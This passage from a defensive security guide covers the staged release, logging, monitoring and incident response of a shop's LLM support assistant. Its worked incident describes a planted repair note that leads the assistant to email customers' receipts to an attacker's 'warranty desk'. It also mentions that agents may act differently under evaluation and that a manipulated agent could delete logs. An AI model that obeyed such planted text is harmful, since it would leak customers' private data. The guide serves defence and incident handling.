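| The chat window loads nothing from an address the model wrote | Planted text changes the advice in fewer than 1% of sampled attacks |
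| The log contains every tool call, and the assistant can't edit it | Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary conversations reach the token budget |
| Staff can switch off each tool within five minutes | Staff catch at least 80% of the fake refund requests in their queue |

Ordinary code enforces every rule in the left column, so the shop can demand perfection there. The developers should check those rules by reading the code and running the scripts that replace the model. A rule that depends on the model's judgement doesn't belong in that column, however important it is.

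The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that some agents may behave differently during evaluation. A rule in the order service, however, works the same way for testers and real customers.

### Releasing in stages

The agencies recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy in steps, and taking them away if it fails. The shop can start with a read-only assistant and add refunds last.

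| Stage | Who uses it | What it can do | Move on after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only trial | Nobody outside the team | Draft answers to copies of recent questions, using invented orders | Staff have checked 300 drafts |
| Staff only | Support staff, who decide what to send | Also look up the order of the customer they are helping | Two weeks, including a practice shutdown |
| Small share | 1% of customers, then 10% | Answer customers directly and pass refund requests to staff | 3,000 conversations |
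| Refunds | The same 10% | Pay refunds up to £50 each and £500 a day | A month in which staff can explain every unusual total |

After that, the shop can open the assistant to everyone and raise the daily limit. It should add past tickets and email separately, with new tests for each, so that staff know which change caused any new problem.

The small-share stage, at 10% of traffic, takes about a month to reach 3,000 conversations. If staff find no case of a particular ordinary failure in all 3,000, its rate is probably below 0.1%. This estimate applies only to failures staff can detect, not to rare attacks.

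The shop should decide beforehand which problems will send the assistant back a stage. A breach of any condition in the left column of the release conditions should do so immediately, because staff under pressure to keep a popular feature will otherwise find reasons to wait. To go back, the shop needs a saved copy of the last good version, including the model version, instructions, tool rules and document collection. It should restore these together, since old instructions may not work with new tools.

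A new model or a reworded instruction can also invalidate earlier test results, so the shop should rerun all the tests after either change. If the supplier offers a fixed model version, the shop should use it, because otherwise the supplier may change the model before the shop has tested the replacement.

### What to record

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists what investigators need from a log. For each conversation, the shop should record:

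- the time, the customer's identity and a conversation number that links all the records;
- the versions of the model and the instructions;
- the customer's messages and the model's exact output;
- every retrieved passage, with its provenance label;
- every tool call, its arguments, the policy check's decision and the result.

The exact output matters because a model may respond differently to the same input the next day, so staff can't count on recreating it. The framework also suggests recording a confidence score, but this would probably help the shop very little, because the score may be just as high when the model has been deceived.

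The log needs little storage if it keeps each piece of text once. A typical conversation contains about 6,000 tokens, or 24 kilobytes, so 30,000 conversations a month take up less than a gigabyte, excluding photographs. Privacy is the larger concern, since the log holds customers' addresses and complaints. The shop might keep the full text for 90 days and the list of passages and tool calls for a year, and give only a few people access. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs, which also stops a manipulated agent from deleting the evidence.

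### Which signals to watch

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) gives examples of alert rules with automatic responses. One rule suspends access when an internet address causes more than 50 failed content checks within ten minutes. This would catch someone sending repeated attacks through the chat window, but not a planted ticket, because its instructions take effect in other customers' sessions.

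An attack through a planted ticket can also be very slow. If the search retrieves the ticket once a day and the model follows its instructions one time in fifty, it causes a forbidden tool call about every 50 days. An alert that waits for five such calls would take around eight months to fire. When code refuses a call that no legitimate conversation should produce, one refusal is enough reason for a person to investigate.

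| Signal | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The model requests a stranger's order | End the conversation and alert staff |
| Receipts for two unrelated customers go to the same address | Switch off the email tool |
| Someone looks up the order of an invented customer | Alert staff |
| Automatic refunds reach the daily limit | Send further refunds to staff |
| Several conversations with the same passage reach their token budgets | Withdraw the passage until staff have read it |

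As a trap, the shop puts an order for an invented customer in its live database. Nobody has a reason to look it up, so any attempt suggests that someone is searching through records.

Attackers can exploit automatic shutdowns to interrupt the service by setting off the alarm on purpose. That risk is worth accepting for the email tool, because a few hours without emailed receipts does much less harm than a continuing leak. If an alarm stops the whole assistant, the shop can use the same fallback as when the daily budget runs out.

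### One incident, hour by hour

OWASP's example time limits for a critical incident are 15 minutes to contain it, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. OWASP also rates an incident's severity by its worst effect rather than the average, so a leak of private data can be critical even if the assistant is otherwise working normally.

Suppose the assistant has been live for five months, with past tickets and email restored. The developers recently let customers send a copy of a receipt to a second address, which is useful for gifts. The code accepts the address if the model marks it as supplied by the customer, which is a mistake because a deceived model can mark any address that way.

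Eleven days ago, staff published a repair note that an LLM had drafted from a ticket. The reviewer missed a sentence describing an outside address as a warranty desk that receives copies of receipts. The note covers several common faults, so the search retrieves it about ten times a day.

At 09:00, an alert shows that receipts for two unrelated customers went to the same address, and code switches off the email tool. The engineer on call reads both conversations and finds that neither customer mentioned the address. The cause is still unknown, so by 09:12 the engineer has also switched off refunds. Customers can still search the help pages or talk to staff.

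At 09:15, the engineer revokes the assistant's credentials for the order, payment and email services. There is no sign that anyone stole them, but replacing them takes minutes. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making copies for investigators before containing an incident. Here, stopping the tools first was better because it deletes nothing and another receipt could have gone out at any moment. The copies still have to come before any clean-up, so the engineer now saves the logs, the document collection and the exact version of the assistant.

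**10:00.** Staff see in the log that both conversations retrieved the same repair note. They use its provenance label to find the original ticket and the account that opened it. They withdraw the note, delete its passages and embeddings from the live search, and quarantine everything else from that account. They also search for the outside address in other documents, saved conversations and customers' stored preferences, and find it in a second note that nobody has retrieved yet.

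**11:00.** The team checks what left the system. The assistant retrieved the note in 110 conversations, and the tool records confirm that it sent two receipts, each with a name, address and order. Two staff members read all 110 conversations, which takes nearly two hours, and find a third customer whom the assistant told to write to the false warranty desk. The harmful instruction was in the text of the reply, so the team could not have found it in the tool records.

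At 13:00, the developers try to reproduce the leak in a sandbox, using the saved copies and invented customers. If the model follows the note one time in fifty, they need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a leak. They do the runs and see three. They then change the rule so that a customer can enter a second address only in a form outside the chat. To test the fix, they use a script in place of the model to call the email tool with another address, and the tool rejects the call. This is better evidence than another 150 conversations without a leak, which could still occur with a 2% failure rate.

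**At 15:00,** staff check every refund from the 110 conversations, find nothing wrong and switch refunds back on. Email stays off until the full set of tests has passed. Leaving it off misses OWASP's eight-hour target for part of the service, but sending receipts late does little harm.

**16:00.** The shop tells the two customers whose receipts leaked exactly what the emails contained and when they were sent, and warns them about callers who quote their order details. It tells the third customer not to trust any reply from the warranty desk. A lawyer starts the report to the data protection regulator. Under UK law, the shop generally has 72 hours to file it after becoming aware of a reportable breach. Other countries have different rules.

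The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks that looks for faults in the system rather than someone to blame. At the shop, the reviewer missed one sentence, but the more serious fault was that the developers added a new email destination without listing the path to it as a threat. The team now adds the planted note to its attack tests and the script to the checks that must never fail. It also requires an updated list of paths before anyone releases a feature that can send data somewhere new.
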